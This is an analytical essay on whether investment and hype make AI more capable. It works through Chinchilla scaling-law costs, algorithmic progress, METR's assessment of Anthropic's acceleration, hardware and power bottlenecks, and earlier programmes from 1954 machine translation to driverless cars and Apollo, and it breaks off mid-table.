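Recent research on AI hype often uses language suggesting that hype creates technology. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) sets out to show how ChatGPT "got hyped into being". It examines the web pages of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures such as Sam Altman and Bill Gates, and articles in the *New York Times* from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis finds that the excitement rested on a few recurring themes. Companies presented a program that predicts text as if it were a source of knowledge, journalists reported its uncanny remarks, and both described a battle between technology giants that would end in either salvation or catastrophe.

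This is good evidence about how hype made a chatbot a public sensation. But the hype didn't create the chatbot's abilities, since OpenAI had finished the first ChatGPT model before the public heard of it. By February 2023 the product had 100 million users, who could see for themselves that it wrote fluent answers. Some of the excitement was therefore a response to a real capability. Biggs warns against confusing this ordinary case with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

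Hype may still have helped earlier on. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when the company's best-known model wrote rambling and often incoherent text, and OpenAI spent much of what it raised on computing. Without the promise of AGI, it might have raised less and built its later models more slowly. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that disputes over whether AGI is feasible did not stop OpenAI from raising what was then the largest funding round by any private technology company. The paper's evidence consists of documents and statements by AGI's leading promoters. It supports the claim that promises attract money, but it does not include measurements of what AI systems could do before and after the investment.

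Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, sets out the whole chain from finance to infrastructure to capability to productivity. Herrera stresses that the last link can fail, because a company may own a capable system and get little value from it. The link between infrastructure and capability can also fail, for example if a larger data centre trains a model that is no better at the task. The paper's propositions are conceptual and left for others to test, so they don't show how strong either link is.

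This research is convincing evidence that hype moves attention and money, but none of it shows that hype produces capability. To show that, researchers would need to compare technical approaches that looked equally promising at the start but attracted different amounts of excitement. Such comparisons are hard to find because investors usually get excited about whatever has just begun to work. Researchers could look for cases where funding changed for an unrelated reason, such as a rise in interest rates or the death of a rich patron, and check whether progress on a fixed set of tasks changed too.

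The clearest way for belief to make current AI more capable is through investment in training compute. A company whose investors expect AGI can train a larger model than its revenue would allow, and larger models have usually been better. How much belief can improve AI this way therefore depends on how much each additional dollar of compute improves the models.

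## Calculate what more money buys

Suppose investors give an AI company $1 billion because they believe it will build AGI. The company buys chips and electricity, which it uses to run the calculations that train a model. Training lowers the model's error in predicting text, which may make the model better at useful work. Each step is less certain than the one before it.

### From dollars to arithmetic

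At an illustrative price of $50,000 per B200 chip, including its share of the building, cables and cooling, the company could buy 20,000 chips with $1 billion. Each can perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so this estimate assumes they average 40% of that rate. In 90 days they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations while drawing roughly 30 megawatts. The company could then use the chips to train another model or answer customers' questions, so the run itself would cost much less than $1 billion.

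An engineer could do this calculation before the company signed any contracts and expect to be right to within about a factor of two. The price of a given result also falls over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) attributes this to better chips, which provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms, which provide more performance per operation.

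### The scaling law of 2022

The next step, from arithmetic to lower error, has a formula. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their models 5.5 times larger, but to train them on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They concluded that size and text should grow at the same rate, and fitted a scaling law to the results:

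*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^*a* + *B* ÷ *D*^*b*

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They fitted the formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got noticeably different values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | The model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text | | |
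| *N* | The number of adjustable numbers (parameters) in the model | | |
| *D* | The number of text fragments in its training | | |
| *E* | The error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* and *a* | The size of the error due to a limited model, and how fast it shrinks as *N* grows | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| *B* and *b* | The same for the error due to limited text | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |

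To compute *L*, a program takes the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm of 1 divided by that probability, and averages the result over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of 100% would score 0. A score of 1.97 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

No model could score 0 on real text, because some words can't be predicted with certainty from the words before them. If a sentence begins "She was born in the village of", further training wouldn't reveal which village the writer had in mind. *E* is this irreducible part of the error, so money can reduce only the other two terms. Hoffmann and colleagues identify *E* with the entropy of natural text, meaning how unpredictable the text is in itself. Its value comes from fitting a curve to one collection of text, so it is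 not a limit on intelligence.

Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. For each parameter and each fragment, a chip performs about two operations to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. We can therefore calculate what it costs to halve the reducible error, using the exponents of 2022:

1. Halving *A* ÷ *N*^0.34 requires a model 2^(1 ÷ 0.34) ≈ 7.7 times as large.
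2. Halving *B* ÷ *D*^0.28 requires 2^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 11.9 times as much text.
3. Compute grows with the product of the two, so it must rise 7.7 × 11.9 ≈ 91 times.

With Epoch's exponents, the factors are about 7.3 and 6.7, and compute must rise about 49 times. These corrected values are better to use because Besiroglu and colleagues found that the program behind the original fit had stopped before reaching the best answer, and Hoffmann's group confirmed this. The original paper had also rounded *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the text term by about 13% for a typical training run. Correcting only the rounding lowers the required increase in compute from 91 times to 88 times.

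The two fits also divide the error differently. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice, both fits give a total error of nearly 2, but about 0.25 of it is reducible in the original and only about 0.16 in the replication. The original's 91-fold increase therefore removes more error than the replication's 49-fold one, and the difference in price is smaller than it looks.

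Chinchilla is also an example of knowledge replacing money. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion fragments of text. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion fragments. It did better across a wide range of tests and was cheaper to run because its developers had divided the compute more sensibly between model size and training data.

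### The second billion buys less

The imaginary company's 90-day run would use about 230 times as much compute as Chinchilla's. By the corrected formula, that would lower the error from about 1.97 to 1.88 and raise the typical probability assigned to the right fragment from 14% to 15%. Doubling the run with another $1 billion of chips would lower the error by less than a further 0.01.

If a training run costs $100 million, halving its reducible error costs about $5 billion at the same prices, and halving it again costs about $240 billion. Cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce these costs, but a company that relied on spending alone would soon need more money than investors have.

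This relationship is among the best established in AI, at least within the range researchers have tested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice about dividing a budget held up well. Predictions for much larger runs are less reliable. *Skaling* (2026) compared formulas on two sets of training runs, and the 2022 formula's errors were larger far outside the fitted range than inside it, by a factor of about three in one set and six in the other. The formula also assumes that the model sees mostly new text, so it doesn't cover a developer who has run out of good text and has to repeat it.

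Developers no longer follow the formula strictly either. The 2022 results imply about 20 fragments of text per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest error only for a fixed training budget. Companies now train some small models on far more text than that, because a small model costs less each time a customer uses it.

### Why a lower error doesn't tell us which tasks become possible

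The error is an average over all kinds of text, and a valuable skill may affect very little of it. Suppose that one fragment in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that further training raises the model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 99%. The model is now good at sums, but its average error has fallen by only about 0.0005, less than a tenth of the reduction that the second billion bought. Two models with almost the same error could therefore differ completely on a task that matters to a customer, so nobody can tell from an error of 1.88 whether a model can draft a contract.

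Researchers have to measure the relationship between compute and performance separately for each kind of task. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this for software tasks in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. When they plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales, the points lay close to straight lines over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope shared by all the lines explained about 91% of the variation within them.

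So more compute made these models better at such tasks, and fairly predictably. But the result rests on 30 data points, and the researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks. The lines also flattened somewhat at the top. Llama's developers had trained models of every size on the same text, which isn't the best way to divide a budget, and the flattening shrank when the researchers allowed for this.

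The 2022 formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a large part of today's training, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. This training uses compute to make more attempts instead of processing more text, and the attempts are most useful when a program can check the results.

Epoch AI found that the acceleration it measured coincided with three changes: heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computing while a model answers, and models that write out their reasoning. One of its indexes, based on a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such tasks. If so, money spent on this training buys large gains on the tasks that developers train models to do and much smaller gains elsewhere.

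Reinforcement learning also shows how a new method can change what a dollar buys. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that in 2024 and 2025 developers gained about two years' worth of ordinary progress without increasing compute faster than before. Someone who projected progress from compute alone would have missed this gain.

### Better algorithms that need bigger computers

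The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. At that pace, it grows 49-fold in about 2.8 years and 91-fold in about 3.2. Algorithms have also improved. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers of language models needed only 1/22,000 as many operations in 2023 as in 2012 to reach the same performance.

That estimate suggests that ideas matter a great deal and a small laboratory with good ones could manage without much money. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where the gain came from. They took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying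 the separate reductions.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the largest compute budgets of 2017. In total, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with the compute budget: the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's way of dividing compute.

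If these results are right, the effects of spending and of better algorithms are hard to separate. A small laboratory that adopted all the best algorithms would gain much less from them than a rich one, and part of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries would come from growing budgets. But this conclusion extrapolates a long way from the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Chinchilla.

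*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithms have mostly helped large runs, but offers another possible reason, which is that researchers developed such algorithms because they expected budgets to keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that work well on a fixed budget, but nobody knows how many there are to find. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the evidence that would help, which is how much models improve at each of several fixed amounts of compute.

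### If the growth of compute slows

Investors can't increase their spending several-fold every year forever. To work out what happens when the growth slows, Whitfill and colleagues reasoned as follows:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and good ideas get harder to find.
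3. Under these conditions, the growth rate of algorithmic quality soon settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute.
4. Both time horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the ratio between the two rates was constant.

This gives a simple rule:

future growth of horizon = (past growth of horizon ÷ past growth of compute) × future growth of compute

If compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. A horizon of 12 hours has to double almost four times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That takes about 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 30 months if compute growth halves.

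Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend suggests. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be longer, at seven years, because less of the progress needed would happen before the slowdown.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Some insiders think it does. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster. On that guess, doubling the compute for experiments would make research about 1.6 times as fast, so more money would speed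 up discovery, but less than proportionally.

But if labour also limits discovery and AI systems can supply much of that labour, algorithms could improve faster even while compute grew slowly. Whitfill and colleagues say their model excludes this possibility. In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat, but it also thought AI would probably automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

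### What made Anthropic faster

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, bears on this assumption. Its staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to the summary that Zvi quotes, the index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

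METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this acceleration, according to the AP report *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). Compute could still have contributed to progress. As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic had quadrupled its training compute every year, both before and after October 2025, compute would have contributed the same amount of progress each year, and only the extra progress would need another explanation. Progress might still have slowed sharply if the company had stopped buying chips.

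According to the Argentine news site Infobae, METR's researchers guessed that about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026 came from using AI in research, mostly to assist people. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Saving one person's time doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor, especially if everyone is waiting for the same chips.

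The 1.9 figure may also overstate the change, because the index covers tasks that are easy to grade and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. AP also mentions disagreement within METR's team.

Readers can't check the 80% themselves and have to trust METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that the redactions included the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, which would have been the most useful part for working out what money buys. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the plausible explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster.

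According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

This contradicts METR less than it seems. An AI company also pays for experiments, data, staff and running its own AI agents, and spending on these may have sped up while training compute kept growing at the same rate. Some of the money may even be part of both explanations. If a researcher runs $1,000 worth of agents a day, METR would count the result as a benefit of AI, and an economist could count the $1,000 as an input.

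The explanations lead to different expectations. If AI now lets Anthropic make more progress per dollar, the company could keep its faster pace on a steady budget. If the company mainly bought more inputs, the pace should drop when its spending stops accelerating. On the published evidence, Imas and Garicano's account is a serious alternative to METR's, and METR saw data that nobody else can examine.

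Part of the acceleration may also reflect that Anthropic started from behind, as Naam points out. Benjamin Todd suggested the same about its Mythos model earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*. He also suggested an unusually large increase in training compute as a cause, but METR's finding makes this less likely to explain the whole period.

### What money cannot hurry

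METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months, although it changed its mind about these limits several times during the assessment. This finding is about one rich company, which can outbid others for whatever is scarce. If every AI company doubles its offer while chip factories are already running at capacity, prices rise and the number of chips stays the same.

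AI chips, for example, need a special kind of fast memory that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make in large quantities. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire memory output for 2026. Building more factories takes years. Micron started building one in Idaho in 2023 and, at the end of 2025, expected its first output in mid-2027. Meanwhile AI companies outbid phone and computer makers, and Xataka notes that consumers have lived with the resulting component shortage for a year.

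Getting electricity can take even longer. Before a large data centre can connect to the grid, the local utility may have to build substations and transmission lines. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres, warned that new large sites might wait up to seven years. Some companies pay to avoid the queue. Elon Musk's xAI had its first 100,000 chips running in a disused factory in Memphis within 122 days in 2024, partly by bringing in mobile gas turbines. But only a few companies make large turbines, and by 2025 buyers had to wait several years for those too.

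The component that is slowest to expand limits total computing capacity. For example, 20,000 chips with enough power for 10,000 do the work of 10,000. Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti find something similar for the whole economy. In their model, automation speeds up growth, but remarkably slowly, because output depends on "weak links", the tasks that improve least.

Training itself also takes time, and doubling the number of chips doesn't always halve it. A program adjusts the model after each batch of text, and each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one. More chips can process a larger batch at once, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves the adjustment.

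Experiments outside the computer can be slower. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) argues that progress would slow if models could improve only by running scientific experiments or acting in the world, though it reports no sign of such a slowdown at the time. A company that promises an agent able to learn a job over six months needs at least six months to test whether it can. If the company has promised the agent within four months, no amount of money can produce the evidence in time.

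### Meta pays to catch up

Meta's recent history is a useful test because the company was rich throughout. Its capital spending was already about $39 billion in 2024. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. The version that had ranked near the top of a popular leaderboard turned out to be experimental and different from the one Meta released. The company then postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the series.

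Meta responded by spending much more. In June 2025 it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It also offered very large pay packages to researchers at rival companies. Meta's capital spending rose to about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year.

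In April 2026, about ten months after hiring Wang, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model under his leadership. It was a large improvement on Llama 4 and brought Meta much closer to its rivals. But in September, the top models in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Meta paid for extra chips, new staff and changes in method all at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the recovery. Llama 4 had already shown that spending tens of billions of dollars a year didn't guarantee a model as good as the leading ones.

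Still, a company trying to catch up has a big advantage over one trying to be first. It knows the capability is feasible, and it can read what others have published and hire people who have already built such a system. When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, rivals learned that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and described its method in a paper. Before o1 appeared, Google had far more computing power than OpenAI, but OpenAI still released such a model first.

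Catching up isn't guaranteed either. Inflection, a start-up with experienced founders, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. Within a year, Microsoft had hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and the consumer chatbot was no longer Inflection's main business.

An observer judging a well-funded promise should therefore ask whether anyone already has the capability. If a rival has it, a company with a large budget can hire some of the people who know how to build it, which makes success considerably more likely. If nobody has it, the company can't hire anyone who already knows how to build it.

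## Compare earlier programmes that were funded before a method existed

Long before AGI, governments and companies funded other capabilities that nobody had yet built. Their promises, spending, obstacles and results give a rough idea of what money can do without a proven method.

### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer system they had built to translate Russian sentences into English. The operator who typed in the sentences knew no Russian. The demonstration made the front page of the *New York Times* the next day. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, forecast that computers might be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years".

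According to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the system had only 250 dictionary entries, for word stems and endings, and six rules for word order and the choice between meanings. The Russian word *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". A code in its dictionary entry made the computer check the previous word for a matching code. If that word was *nauka* ("science"), its code selected "of". The team chose the sentences itself, mostly from organic chemistry, and wrote the rules to suit them. Dostert told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

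American government agencies then paid for a decade of research. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that the official figure was $20 million, but thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer, because much of the total went to computer equipment or work that had little to do with translation. Anthony Oettinger, who had worked on machine translation at Harvard, thought the demand for it rested partly on illusion, which he blamed on overzealous propagandists and "the wishful thinking of potential users" (Oettinger, 1963).

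Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had appointed in 1951 to study machine translation, explained the technical obstacle. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagines a boy who finds the toy box he was looking for. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but no dictionary or grammar of the time contained that fact.

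Looking at the neighbouring words doesn't solve the problem. A rule that translated "pen" as the writing tool whenever "inkstand" was nearby would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong. When colleagues suggested giving the computer the missing facts, Bar-Hillel replied that there was no end to them. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. People work such things out when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a computer do the same.

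Bar-Hillel also saw why early progress had misled people. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible meanings, only 81 translations remain (3⁴ = 81) and the job looks almost finished. But the last few choices require knowledge of the world, so Bar-Hillel expected them to take many times as much work as all the others.

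In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee, known as ALPAC, to advise the agencies funding machine translation research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct its system's output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. In one test with physics texts, people who read the uncorrected output were 21% slower and 10% less accurate than those who read a human translation.

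ALPAC also printed recent translations beside some from 1954, and the older ones were easier to read. Hutchins calls this comparison flawed because the 1954 system had to handle only a few selected sentences. His objection is fair, but it also means that the famous 1954 demonstration gave almost no evidence of how well a machine could translate general text.

Useful general translation came decades later, with a different method. In the late 1980s IBM researchers began using the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, to calculate which words and phrases usually correspond. Google launched a service based on such statistics in 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016. Today's language models easily translate Bar-Hillel's toy box example. He was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong to claim that no "imaginable program"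 could choose the right meaning of "pen". He assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down, but a model can learn much of it from enormous amounts of text.

### Japan's Fifth Generation, 1982 to 1992

Japan's trade ministry promised computers that would reason, hold conversations and translate. It spent more than $400 million over ten years, mostly on computers designed for logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the machine searches for a chain of rules that answers a question.

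The number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. If ten rules could apply at each step, there are 10¹⁰ possible chains of ten steps. A machine 1,000 times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. Good advice about which rules to try first would help much more than speed, but people had to supply that advice along with all the facts, which was the same problem Bar-Hillel had identified.

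The engineers did build fast parallel machines for logic. But by 1992 ordinary computers had improved so much that few customers wanted special ones, and the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) concludes that the project improved Japan's computing infrastructure, but that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew during those ten years. Computers that converse fluently arrived about thirty years later than planned. They run on chips descended from graphics hardware and learned from text instead of hand-written rules.

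### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The United States responded to Japan with its own programme. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, spent an extra $1 billion over ten years on machines that were supposed to see, hear, speak and think.

Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, thought research was too unpredictable for detailed promises, but his director, Robert Cooper, needed something Congress would pay for. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper therefore built the pitch around three military applications with target dates, and this won DARPA its larger budget. The best known of the three was a self-driving vehicle.

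The vehicle was an eight-wheeled box the size of a small lorry. A camera filmed the road, one program detected the road's edges, and another steered between them. In May 1985 it covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace. The rules allowed it to drive without vision for a quarter of the distance.

The program kept losing the road because a road's appearance changes with the light and the weather. Low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac confused it, as did shadows, fresh asphalt and dirt left by lorries. A research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, since both have firm, straight edges.

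Each fix relied on an assumption that soon proved wrong. One program was fast but worked only on flat ground. Its successor could handle hills but not curves, and the next could handle both but ran too slowly. A faster computer would have increased the speed, but no computer could make up for the lack of a general method for turning millions of points of light into a picture of the scene.

The promise made matters worse. The vehicle's builders had to give their first demonstration in May 1985, but MIT, one of the laboratories meant to supply better vision, didn't get its contract until that August. The builders couldn't risk experimental technology, so they bought most of their parts off the shelf.

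DARPA eventually cancelled the vehicle, but the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes it as the next major advance in autonomous outdoor driving. The Pilot's Associate, a program to advise fighter pilots, also ended unfinished, even though computers became faster much as its planners had expected.

Other parts of the programme did well. Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and by 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise 1,000 words in real time with over 90% accuracy. People claimed that one logistics program had been useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI.

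Speech recognition probably succeeded partly because researchers already had a statistical method, in development since the 1970s, and could count the words a system got wrong. Computer vision had no method or measure as good. This was harder to see at the time. Roland and Shiman note that vision and expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules) had looked like the two most promising technologies but turned out to be the biggest disappointments.

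### Driverless cars since 2015

In December 2015 Elon Musk said Tesla was about two years away from complete autonomy. In 2016 Ford promised that cars without steering wheels would carry paying passengers in 2021. In 2019 Musk predicted a million robotaxis for the following year. By 2022 the self-driving industry had spent about $100 billion, according to a Bloomberg report.

This time engineers had a method for self-driving that was improving. In DARPA's 2004 desert race, the best vehicle drove about seven of the 142 miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started its own project in 2009, and after 2012 neural networks made cars much better at recognising objects in camera images. In California, Google's test drivers had to take over about 0.8 times per 1,000 miles in 2015 and 0.2 times per 1,000 miles in 2016.

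The obstacle for self-driving cars was the variety of rare situations they could meet. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the collision. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and each time it changed the label it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It also didn't account for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Engineers can correct such faults once they find them, but they can't list them all in advance.

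Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time. On American roads, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. Suppose that a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is

*e*^(−*n* ÷ 80 million)

This falls to 5% only after about 240 million miles. A company can buy more cars to cover the distance sooner, but it would be reckless to put thousands of cars on public roads before it has good evidence that they are safe.

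All three deadlines passed. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. But Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car, and started removing the employees from some cars in January 2026.

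Waymo's safety record looks good. In 127 million driverless miles to September 2025, the company counted about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. Waymo made this comparison itself, though it publishes the underlying data. The distance was too short to say much about deaths, since human drivers would be expected to cause only one or two over that many miles. Rare events remain a problem. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road and the company suspended its service.

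So the capability arrived late and in a narrower form than Musk had promised. Waymo's cars stay within areas the company has mapped in detail, and remote staff advise cars that get stuck. Waymo needed plenty of money because years of testing brought in almost no revenue, but General Motors also had plenty and still gave up.

### Apollo and the Manhattan Project

People who want a huge AI programme often point to the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Both projects were expensive and achieved their governments' goals within a few years.

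The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and experiments in 1939 showed that a uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons when it splits, which can split more nuclei. If each split causes two more, nearly a kilogram of uranium has split after 80 rounds. Physicists could therefore calculate that a bomb was possible in principle. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and President Roosevelt approved full-scale spending on the project later that month.

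Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the kind that a bomb needs, and nobody was sure how to separate it in quantity, so the Manhattan Project paid for several methods at once. In 1944 the physicists found that their simplest bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium, and they had a different one ready within about a year.

Apollo cost about $25 billion. When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, people had known the laws of motion for almost three centuries, and a man had already orbited the Earth. Engineers still had to solve problems they didn't fully understand. Pressure waves in the burning fuel were destroying the Moon rocket's giant F-1 engines. The engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the metal plate that sprayed in the fuel until the waves died away by themselves. This took about 2,000 full-scale tests. As with the shuttle's engines, money could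 make up for missing knowledge because engineers had an engine to test.

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published three rules in 2008 that help explain such successes. They were writing about social problems, such as disease and illiteracy. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they argued that a technology is likely to solve a problem if:

1. The technology itself contains most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
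2. People can judge the result by clear criteria that few dispute.
3. Research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccines satisfy all three. A vaccine works even in a badly run health system, doctors can count the cases it prevents, and researchers have been improving the same basic idea for more than two centuries. Teaching children to read has no such basic idea to build on, and no method has won lasting acceptance.

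Apollo also satisfied the rules. A rocket that works one day will usually work on another, everyone could see whether the astronauts landed and came home, and engineers were improving rockets that already flew. The Manhattan Project easily satisfied the first two rules, but the working core it built on was only weeks old when Roosevelt approved the full programme. Machine translation in 1954 failed the first and third rules, because a correct translation depends on knowledge that the reader had and the machine lacked.

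The third rule can be hard to apply before the outcome is known. Dostert thought his six rules were a core that others could build on. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) call the rules a broad heuristic with advantages and disadvantages, and propose a more formal version for screening technologies.

### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks had the opposite problem, a method with little funding. By 1986 researchers had a practical way to train networks with several layers, and in the late 1990s banks used networks to read handwritten cheques. Most of the field still preferred other methods. According to Roland and Shiman, neural-network research influenced Strategic Computing in the late 1980s but lost prominence before the programme ended.

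In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to label ImageNet photographs. They had trained it on 1.2 million pictures in about a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry, and large investments soon followed.

More money would probably have brought this result forward by some years, but hardly by two decades. Training the network took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of 1990, could perform at most about 2.7 × 10⁹ operations a second, so it would have needed nearly six years. A sponsor with a billion dollars could have bought dozens of Crays, but there was no World Wide Web from which to collect a million photographs, and the researchers of 2012 also used training techniques that nobody had worked out in 1990.

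Gamers had paid for the development of the chips, and millions of people had put their photographs online for their own reasons. An AI programme can therefore benefit greatly from spending unrelated to AI.

### What the comparison supports

| Programme | Money | What people had at the start | Result by the promised date | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation (1954) | $12–20 million | Rules that worked on chosen sentences | No useful general translation | Translation learned from text, from the 1990s |
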